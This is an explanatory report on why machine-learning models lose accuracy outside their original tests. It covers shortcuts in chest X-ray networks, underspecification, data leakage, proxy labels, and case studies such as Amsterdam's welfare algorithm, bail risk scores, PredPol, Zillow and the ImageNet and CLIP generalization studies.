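Simple arithmetic shows what can happen when a model relies on a shortcut, as the pneumonia networks may have done. Suppose that a hospital scans 80% of its ill patients on a portable machine, because they are too weak to leave their beds, and only 20% of its healthy patients. A rule that ignores the picture and calls everyone scanned on the portable machine ill has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A second hospital scans half of each group on a portable machine. If 20% of patients are ill at both hospitals, the rule does this well:

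| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients on the portable machine | 80% | 50% |
| Healthy patients on the portable machine | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 80% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 20% |

At the second hospital, a flagged patient is no more likely to be ill than anyone else. That would be true whether the hospital scanned 90% or 10% of both ill and healthy patients on the portable machine. If a third hospital used its portable machine mainly to screen healthy people, the rule would do worse than guessing.

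In this example, the disease is the same everywhere, but the relation between the machine and the disease changes. A model that relies on the shortcut is therefore vulnerable to a shift that wouldn't matter to a doctor reading the picture. A held-out test at the first hospital can't reveal the problem, because the held-out patients were assigned to the same machines for the same reasons.

Real networks usually combine shortcuts with genuine signs of disease, so they lose only part of their accuracy. Some shortcuts come from doctors' own work. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that networks that detect collapsed lungs did worse when the researchers excluded X-rays showing a chest drain, the usual treatment. A network that relies on drains is good at finding patients whom doctors have already treated, and those patients need it least.

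Sometimes an algorithm passes its tests by relying on an accidental pattern in the data. The Carnegie Mellon notes describe a student project that sorted tissue samples into healthy and diseased. It did very well in cross-validation but failed on new samples. The pathologists had photographed the two groups in separate batches, with light from the left for healthy samples and from the right for diseased ones, and the program had learned to recognise the direction of the light.

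### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020 several research teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data explained this accuracy. The teams had typically taken their COVID-19 images from one collection and their other images from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections as a shortcut.

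DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset, with 408 COVID-19 images, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from the National Institutes of Health. They trained networks on it and tested them on held-out images and on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They also did the reverse, training on the Spanish images and testing on the first dataset.

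| Training data | AUROC on held-out images | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collections | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The researchers say the first network lost half of its performance, meaning half of its margin over guessing, which scores 0.5. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that accuracy "was reduced by half", which overstates the loss.

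The second row is more surprising, because the researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data, where the images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. But the images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital and an earlier collection, and those differences were apparently enough to create shortcuts.

A drop in performance alone doesn't prove that a network used shortcuts, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Performance dropped as much for simpler models, which some researchers think are less prone to shortcuts. The two datasets also defined COVID-19 differently. Images from scientific papers probably showed visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

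The researchers then swapped the left-right markers, which differed in style between the collections, in one pair of X-rays. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the patient without the disease, but fell only from nearly 100% to about 99% for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This is strong evidence that the marker mattered, though the small drop for the patient with COVID-19 suggests that the images contained plenty of other clues.

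Some of those clues may have worked in Spain as well. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both datasets. If COVID-19 was more common in the same sex in both places, this would have raised the score on outside images too. A good result in an external test therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned to detect disease. DeGrave and colleagues go further, concluding that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That may be right, but they didn't measure how much of the performance that remained in Spain came from shortcuts.

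Some training methods make a network ignore which source an image came from. These can't work when every ill patient comes from one source and every healthy patient from another, because the network then can't separate the effects of the source from those of the disease. DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors' use of such networks was probably "rare or nonexistent", since they normally diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

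### Underspecification

Two models built in the same way from the same data often fail in different ways, so shortcuts cannot fully explain the failures. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue that training data often do not determine which of many equally good models a developer will get, a problem they call underspecification.

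Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the infection spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, β could be 0.3 with D at 10 days, or 0.7 with D at 2 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second less than 5%.

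Neural networks have millions of such numbers to set. Training starts from random values, which are fixed by an arbitrary number called the random seed. The choice of seed can determine which solution the network ends up with. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a well-known image-recognition network on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They then gave the copies the standard test and several stress tests, each using pictures altered in a particular way.

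| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pictures | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Brightened pictures | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

The copies scored almost the same on the standard test. On pixelated pictures, the spread in their scores was more than 20 times as large, and a copy's standard score didn't usefully predict how it would do. All the copies shared in the fall in the average score, from 75.9% to 19.7%, while underspecification explains the spread around that lower average.

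Pixelation was the most extreme case, and the spread was small on brightened pictures. A larger network, first trained on a much larger set of images, did far better on pixelated pictures (55.5%), but its copies still differed about nine times as much on them as on standard pictures. These networks are old, so we can't infer much about current ones from the exact figures.

The problem also affects medical systems. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The AUROC varied more between copies on that camera than on the standard test. Two copies had almost equally well-calibrated risk predictions on the familiar cameras, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one.

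An external test applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the developer trains it again, even with the same data and code, the new version may score the same on the developer's own test data but differently elsewhere. This matters for products such as version 2 of Epic's sepsis alarm, which each hospital can train for itself.

### Data leakage

Sometimes an algorithm does worse elsewhere because its test result was wrong to begin with. This can happen through data leakage, when a model gets information in its test that it wouldn't have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe eight types. The most basic is having no separate test set, and the others are easier to miss.

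A common mistake is to put images of the same patient in both the training data and the test set. Suppose a team has ten scans of each of 100 patients and assigns the 1,000 scans to the two sets at random. Nearly every patient then appears in both. A network can learn to recognise patients by the shape of their bones and associate each one with a diagnosis. It will then do well in the test and badly on new patients. If the team had kept all of each patient's scans in the same set, the test would have shown how badly the network does on new patients.

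Leakage can also happen before training starts. Researchers with 10,000 genetic measurements might pick the 20 most closely related to a disease in all their patients, and only then set some patients aside for testing. Even if every measurement is random noise, a few will correlate with the disease by chance. Because the researchers included the test patients when choosing those measurements, the correlation will also appear in the test.

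In other cases, the model uses an input that reveals the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis alarm raises a similar problem because it used antibiotic orders as an input.

A 2023 paper counted 294 papers affected by data leakage, across 17 fields. The latest version of the count, updated in May 2024 on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, lists 648 papers in 30 fields. It draws on 41 papers in which researchers examined work in their own field.

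Twenty of the 41 reviews state how many papers they examined. Together they examined 1,014 and found errors in 560, or 55%. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share is 48%. People are more likely to review a field if they suspect a problem, so the share across all of science may well be lower. But the total number must be far higher than 648, since nobody has checked most papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call the count "a vast underestimate" in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*.

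They also define leakage broadly. Their eight types include testing a model in one place and making claims about another, and they give the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues as an example. It seems clearer to call that distribution shift, because the model's score was correct for the hospital where it was first tested.

Leakage can make a new method look better than an old one when it isn't. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies in which complex machine learning models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Every study that reported this advantage contained leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better.

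### Labels that stand in for the real goal

A model can only learn to predict what somebody recorded, and that may not be what its users care about. Judges want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested the person again. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) warns that a model can predict arrests accurately but crime quite inaccurately, particularly because arrest rates differ by race even for offences that people of different races commit at about the same rate.

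Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two districts reoffend. Police catch half of the reoffenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, so the records show re-arrest rates of 10% and 5%. A model trained on these records will rate people in the first district as twice as risky. Its predictions will closely match the held-out records, because those records contain the same error. Adding more data of the same kind won't correct it.

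A proxy can also cause errors when a model is used in a new place. Suppose a model is trained on arrests, as a proxy for crime, in a city where police catch offenders at a higher rate in some areas than in others. In a city where police catch offenders at the same rate everywhere, the model's predictions will be wrong even about arrests.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Earlier decisions often determine whose outcomes get recorded. A bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, and a court only learns whether defendants reoffend if a judge releases them.

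Suppose a bank receives applications from 1,000 people without steady jobs. Its loan officers meet them all and lend to the 100 who impress them most, for example because a relative has promised to help. Five of the 100 fail to repay. The relatives' promises aren't in the database, so a model trained on the bank's records learns that people without steady jobs have a 5% risk of failing to repay. The bank then replaces its loan officers with the model, which approves all 1,000, and 300 of them fail to repay.

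The bank needed p(y | x) but had data only on p(y | x, approved). A held-out test would have confirmed the 5%, because the held-out cases were also people the loan officers had approved. The Sepsis-3 definition leaves a similar gap for patients whom clinicians never treated.

### When predictions change the data

When people act on a model's predictions, they change the records developers later use to judge and retrain it. As the eviction example in the first section showed, a successful intervention can make a model look inaccurate. Retraining can also cause harm. Suppose a hospital model rates a certain blood result as dangerous, so doctors treat every patient who has it, and most survive. A new model trained on these records would rate the result as fairly harmless, and doctors who trusted it might stop giving the treatment that kept those patients alive.

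Feedback can also make a wrong prediction look right. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month, and police record 50% of offences where they patrol heavily and 25% elsewhere. If a model sends the patrols to the first neighbourhood, police will record 50 offences there and 25 in the second. A model retrained on those records will send the patrols back to the first neighbourhood every month, and its predictions about recorded crime will keep coming true.

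People may also adapt to a model. Coston and colleagues list this strategic behaviour among the reasons a sound system can become unreliable. If applicants discover that a lender's model favours people who have held an account for two years, more of them will open accounts early, and an account's age will be a weaker predictor of repayment.

### Telling the causes apart

An investigator who finds that a model does worse in a new place should first check the original test, because the model may never have done as well as reported. Reading the published paper is seldom enough. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have found the errors in the civil war studies that way. The investigator has to go through the code and data, separate the test cases properly from the training data, and run the test again.

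If the original score holds up, these checks can narrow down the cause:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Different definition of the outcome | Relabel the new cases by the old definition | The drop shrinks |
| Different mix of cases | Reweight the original cases to resemble the new ones | The score on the original cases falls by a similar amount |
| Different base rate | Compare sensitivity and specificity in both places | Both hold steady while positive predictive value changes |
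| Changed relation between facts and outcomes | Compare cases with the same recorded facts in both places | Their outcomes differ |
| Shortcut | Alter or remove the suspected feature | Predictions change although the disease hasn't |
| Underspecification | Retrain several times with different seeds | The copies agree at home and differ in the new place |

Cai and colleagues find comparable cases by training a second model to predict whether a case came from the old place or the new one. Cases that this model can't reliably classify are similar enough to compare. If the original algorithm's error on them differs between the two places, that points to a change in how the cases' features relate to outcomes. The method needs some recorded outcomes from the new place, but fewer than building a new model would.

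Researchers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each look for one kind of difference between images with and without COVID-19. They found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular dataset compiled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. These programs can find only the kinds of shortcuts that someone thought to look for.

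A model can also score lower because the new patients are harder to tell apart, so Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest comparing it with a model built from local data. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) supports this with simulated data, in which even the best possible predictor, built with full knowledge of the new setting, scored lower when the cases were harder.

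Several causes usually operate at once, and there may be no single correct way to divide the increase in error among them. At Hospital C in the first example, the error rose from 8% to 20%. If we change the mix of patients first and then the risk among older patients, each accounts for 6 of the 12 points. If we change the risk first, it accounts for only 2 points and the mix for 10, because the original hospital had few older patients. Averages can also hide which groups are affected. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes looking first for subgroups in which performance fell sharply, and then for the variables responsible. At Hospital C, this would identify the older patients.

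None of these checks will expose a bad proxy or missing outcomes if the investigator uses the same kind of records as the developer. Finding those problems takes information from outside the system. A city could compare arrest records with surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. A bank could lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses in order to learn how many would repay.

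## Do algorithms used by governments and companies keep their promises in practice?

Governments use algorithms to predict who will make a mistake on a welfare form, miss a court date or drop out of school, and companies use them to predict prices. Laws, markets and people's habits can change after developers collect their data, and even an accurate prediction helps only if somebody can act on it. Several of these systems fell well short of what their owners expected. Others improved decisions, and the officials they were meant to help often made poor decisions without them.

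### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describe the model and its results, which journalists later obtained.

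The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and how many addresses they had on file, but not their nationality, gender or age. The city then ran it on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

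How biased a model looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

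The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and on Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If two groups differ in how often their applications have problems, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another is therefore too strong.

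To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to problem applications from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for applications with nothing wrong. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city told the public in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model judged applications better than a staff member could.

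In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

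Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which seems right. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Among Dutch applicants, the original model caught 44% of the problem applications and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. If 7% of applications had a problem, a model with those error rates would flag roughly 27% of all applicants and be right about one time in nine. The pilot did better than that, probably because ordinary applicants are easier to clear than people caseworkers already found suspicious. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations.

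The reversed bias is harder to explain. The correction may have suited only the cases used to make it, as happened with chest X-ray networks at new hospitals. But the pilot was small, perhaps too small to show whether the correction had worked, and the journalists give no margin of error. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men, a rate 22% higher would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of 800 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

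It is also unclear whether Smart Check was less fair than the caseworkers. The city had tested the caseworkers' decisions and found that they, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. When the city dropped the model, it went back to a process with the same biases. The sources disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced them, so the city couldn't compare the two directly.

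### Bail scores and old data

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial or must first pay cash bail. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that over 60% of Americans live in places that use a risk score to inform these decisions. Many reformers hoped the scores would lead judges to jail fewer people.

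*Danger Ahead* (Koepke and Robinson, 2018) argues that risk scores can work against the reforms they come with, because developers build them from records of how defendants behaved under the old rules. For example, if 20% of a group used to miss their court dates, and a county lowers that to 14% by texting reminders and offering rides to court, the score will still put their risk at 20%. Judges may then jail some people whom the reform has made safe to release. Koepke and Robinson call such outdated predictions "zombie predictions". Coston and colleagues likewise warn that a policy change can soon undermine a previously valid system.

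Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text message reminders cut missed court dates for low-level offences in New York City by about a fifth. But a reform can raise the average risk among released defendants, for example by sending home people whom judges would once have kept in jail. Koepke and Robinson are right that old data are a poor guide after a reform, but risk scores based on those data won't always be too high.

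New York City, which had used the same score since 2003, also shows how outdated a score can become. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reports that on more recent cases the old score recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants and 41.1% of white defendants. A new score recommended release for about 84% of each group, and its designers expected no increase in missed court dates or new crime. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, which the designers set to recommend release for as many people as possible without raising the failure rate. Ludwig's research centre helped to build the new score, and the score's formal evaluation was still in progress.

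### Did the scores change what judges did?

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which covers more than a million criminal cases, found that judges set bail quite differently at first, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. Over time, the judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial increased, and the score had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

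A large county in Texas had better results. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* compares people booked into jail just before and just after the county adopted a risk assessment score. Detention fell, mainly among poor defendants. Violent offences before trial did not increase, though non-violent ones may have risen slightly.

New Jersey, often cited as a success, adopted its score in 2017 as part of a reform that also nearly abolished cash bail. Liu and colleagues point out that the effect of a score is hard to separate from the effects of the wider reforms around it.

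Randomised trials avoid this problem. Researchers ran two of the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history that dozens of American jurisdictions use. It rates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the ratings into a recommendation. In both trials, chance determined whether the judge saw the score. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report on Dane County in Wisconsin, and Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, on four counties in Utah. Their counts work out as follows:

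| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Score recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judge required no cash bail, score hidden | 75% | 18% |
| Judge required no cash bail, score shown | 74% | 24% |

The score's recommendations were about equally lenient in Dane County and Utah, but judges in Dane County were more lenient to begin with. They already released more people without bail than the score recommended, and seeing the score barely changed how many they released this way. Judges in Utah required cash bail from most of the defendants for whom the score recommended release without it, and seeing the score made them somewhat more lenient. The score's accuracy would have been little help in predicting whether it would reduce the number of people in jail, because its effect depended on what judges were doing before.

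The records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, but researchers can still compare decisions made with and without the score because random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike. Suppose judges without the score release 50 of every 100 defendants, of whom 41 stay out of trouble, while judges with the score release 60, of whom 50 stay out of trouble. The judges with the score have released nine more people who stay out of trouble and one more who doesn't.

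Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make the Dane County judges' decisions more accurate. Following the score's recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving decisions to the judges, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

In Utah, about 16% of defendants were arrested again within two years when the judge didn't see the score, and about 17% when the judge did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Imai and colleagues argue that whether the score improved decisions depends on how harmful one thinks cash bail is, and that a higher estimate of that harm favors the score.

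### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gives schools a risk score for each middle-school student, so that teachers can help those who might not graduate. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly a decade of records and found that it ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out.

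To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just above and just below the thresholds at which the system changes a student's label. Suppose the system labels students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating is below 80%. Students at 79% and 81% are otherwise very similar, but only those at 79% get the label. If students just below the threshold later graduate more often than those just above it, the label and any help it prompted probably made the difference.

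Perdomo and colleagues found that the labels might have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but they couldn't rule out that the labels had no effect. Their method also measures the effect only on students near a threshold, and students at much higher risk might have gained more or less from a warning. Liu and colleagues summarise the result as "weak or null effects", which is fair if it isn't taken as proof that the warnings did nothing.

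The system ranked students well, but its warnings were often wrong. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported in 2023 that nearly three-quarters of the students predicted not to graduate on time did. Most students in Wisconsin graduate, so many false alarms were to be expected.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needs individual scores. Dropping out is concentrated in certain schools and districts, and they argue that directing help there would reach the students who need it about as well as using individual scores. If so, better predictions would add little, and the money might do more good spent on tutors.

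### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought software from PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, that predicted where and when crimes would happen so that officers could patrol those places. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues (2015) found that the company's method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did, and that crime fell when officers patrolled the areas it identified. Several of the researchers had a stake in the company.

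In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the software had made for Plainfield in 2018. Fewer than 100 (below 0.5%) matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported to the police. The predictions were for places that the police had not patrolled, so the result can't be explained by the company's argument that patrols deter crime and make correct predictions look wrong. A police captain told The Markup that the department had hardly used the software, and the department later stopped using it.

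The low hit rate has to be compared with the rate expected from guessing, because each prediction covered a square only 500 feet across. If a city has 600 such squares and one burglary a day, a square picked at random will have a burglary about one day in 600, or 0.17% of the time. Software with a hit rate of 0.5% would then be three times better than guessing, but an officer who checked one predicted square a day would still find nothing on 199 days out of 200. So the Plainfield figure doesn't contradict the Los Angeles trial, but it does show that the predictions were of little practical use to a department that wanted officers to be where crimes were about to happen. Even a higher hit rate wouldn't be enough to show that the software predicts crime well, since the crime records reflect where police already patrol.

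### Google Flu Trends and Zillow

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used web searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. In weeks its developers had held back for testing, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, where 1 is a perfect match. It then missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates were about twice the official figures. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer and colleagues, 2014) suggests that changes to Google's search engine, such as recommending further searches to users, were partly responsible. The paper found that a simple projection from the government's slightly out-of-date figures was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Combining the two was more accurate than using either alone, so the searches still contained useful information.

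Zillow, an American property website, began buying and reselling houses in 2018, using algorithms to help set its offers. Zillow said its public price estimates were typically within about 2% of the sale price for homes on the market, but only within about 7% for other homes. In 2021 it wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million in a single quarter and closed the home-buying business, saying it couldn't forecast prices well enough.

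A change in the market was probably only part of Zillow's trouble. A company whose estimates are right on average can still lose money, because owners choose which offers to accept. If half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, owners who know what their homes are worth will accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. The company then overpays for nearly every house it buys. A test on past sales can't reveal this, because nobody in those sales was deciding whether to accept the algorithm's price.

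### Are the flaws inherent?

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that such failures are to be expected whenever an institution uses machine learning to predict people's futures and makes decisions about them on that basis. They list seven recurring flaws:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- Developers can't measure what they really care about, so they predict a stand-in for it.
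- The training data seldom match the people on whom the institution uses the model.
- Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately.
- Technical corrections can't fix differences in performance between groups.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions removes much of the promised efficiency.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

They conclude that developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it.

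Much of the evidence fits the claim that algorithms fail to achieve their goals in practice. Amsterdam's training data looked very different from its ordinary applicants, and Wisconsin's predictions were good but had no clear benefit. But most of the flaws are matters of degree. Amsterdam could have raised its threshold, and New York replaced its old score. Human decision-makers also have some of the same flaws. Judges can't predict social outcomes very accurately either, and they never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released.

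Defenders of algorithms therefore say they should be compared with unaided human decisions. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant quoted in the Pulitzer Center article, asks why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. Ludwig and colleagues cite research on New York judges, who jailed about 10% of the lowest-risk defendants while releasing nearly half of those with a four-in-five chance of failing. In a simulation, an algorithm could have cut detentions by up to 40% without increasing crime or missed court dates. Ludwig and colleagues estimate that even a quarter of the algorithm's benefit would save the city $34.5 million a year.

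Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled its recommendations, and that most of these decisions were no better than random. According to the working paper version, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so some judges have knowledge that the algorithm lacks.

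These results are good evidence that judges often rank defendants badly, but weaker evidence that giving judges an algorithm will help. The 40% comes from a simulation in which the algorithm decides alone, whereas real judges can ignore it, as many did in Kentucky. The Dane County trial also found that judges were more accurate than the score, although that score was a simple points system, not the machine learning model from the simulation. How well an algorithm performs compared with the average judge can vary from city to city.

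There is a clearer success in education. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. The trial can't show how much the prediction contributed, because the students also got advice. In another trial, caseworkers at employment offices largely ignored a tool that recommended a programme for each jobseeker. Wang and colleagues are right that accuracy alone doesn't justify a system, but the Georgia State trial suggests that predictions can be part of a programme that works.

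The comparison with human decisions also leaves out a third possibility, a simple rule that needs no individual prediction. One such rule would be to help whole schools in Wisconsin. Kentucky tried another when it automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. A court considering buying a risk score should compare it with a rule like this, as well as with its judges' current decisions.

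## When do algorithms hold up in new settings?

Some algorithms do almost as well in new settings as in their developers' tests, and a few have improved the work they were built for. The most carefully controlled evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers can score hundreds of models on the same pictures and change one thing at a time. The strongest evidence from real use comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening.

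### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years, and many suspected that the models had adapted to those particular pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 10,000 new pictures. The researchers took candidates from the same photo-sharing website and roughly the same years as the original pictures, and again paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each object. The best model's accuracy dropped from 83% on the original pictures to 72% on the new ones, and most of the other models lost about as much.

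If repeated testing had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had had the most chances to adapt them. In fact the more accurate models lost slightly less. The scores closely followed a straight line:

accuracy on new pictures = 1.11 × accuracy on old pictures − 20.2 points

By this formula, a model that scored 60% on the old pictures would score about 46% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score about 69%, so the better model would still score higher.

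Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were a little harder. They made three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool. The sets differed in how many workers had chosen each picture as an example of its category.

| Average share of workers who chose each picture | Average change from the original score |
|---|---|
| 73% (the main new test) | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

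How the team selected pictures could change the average score by 14 points, even with the same website, the same categories and no labelling mistakes.

### Do scores on old and new data rise together?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in other kinds of data. They trained more than 3,000 models and scored each on cases from the same source as its training data, then on cases from elsewhere. The table gives R², which is 1 when a straight line perfectly predicts the second score from the first and 0 when the line doesn't help at all.

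| Original data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, other models | Cameras in other places | 0.536 |

On most of these datasets, old statistical methods fell on the same line as neural networks. Training on more pictures from the same source raised both scores and moved the model along the line.

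When R² is high, someone choosing between models can usually trust the old ranking, but every model on the line may still lose ten points. Finding out how large the loss will be requires some labelled cases from the new setting.

The pattern did not hold for tissue slides from different hospitals, where the task was to detect tumour in a small patch. Among models that were about 95% accurate at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this variation, but heavily altering the training pictures, for example by changing their colours, reduced it. The pattern was also weak when the researchers added plain random noise to ordinary pictures (R² of 0.44), but much stronger when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures (0.93).

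Nobody can reliably predict which kind of change a new hospital will bring. The slide results are a warning to hospitals in particular, because the old test was almost no help in choosing which model to buy.

### Training on more varied pictures

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures, nearly all of them photographs. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on hundreds of millions of pictures and captions from the web. It did far better than earlier models on sketches, paintings and other material unfamiliar to those models. Either CLIP learned something more general about objects from the larger collection, or the collection already included similar material.

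*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests whether CLIP does well on new pictures mainly because its training data contained near-copies of them. The researchers removed the training pictures that most resembled the test pictures and trained the model again. It did almost as well as before, so near-copies couldn't explain its success.

But this left about 11 million drawings and paintings in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed all of them. They trained CLIP on 57 million photographs, and then on other collections of the same size.

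| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of the photographs replaced by drawings and paintings | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

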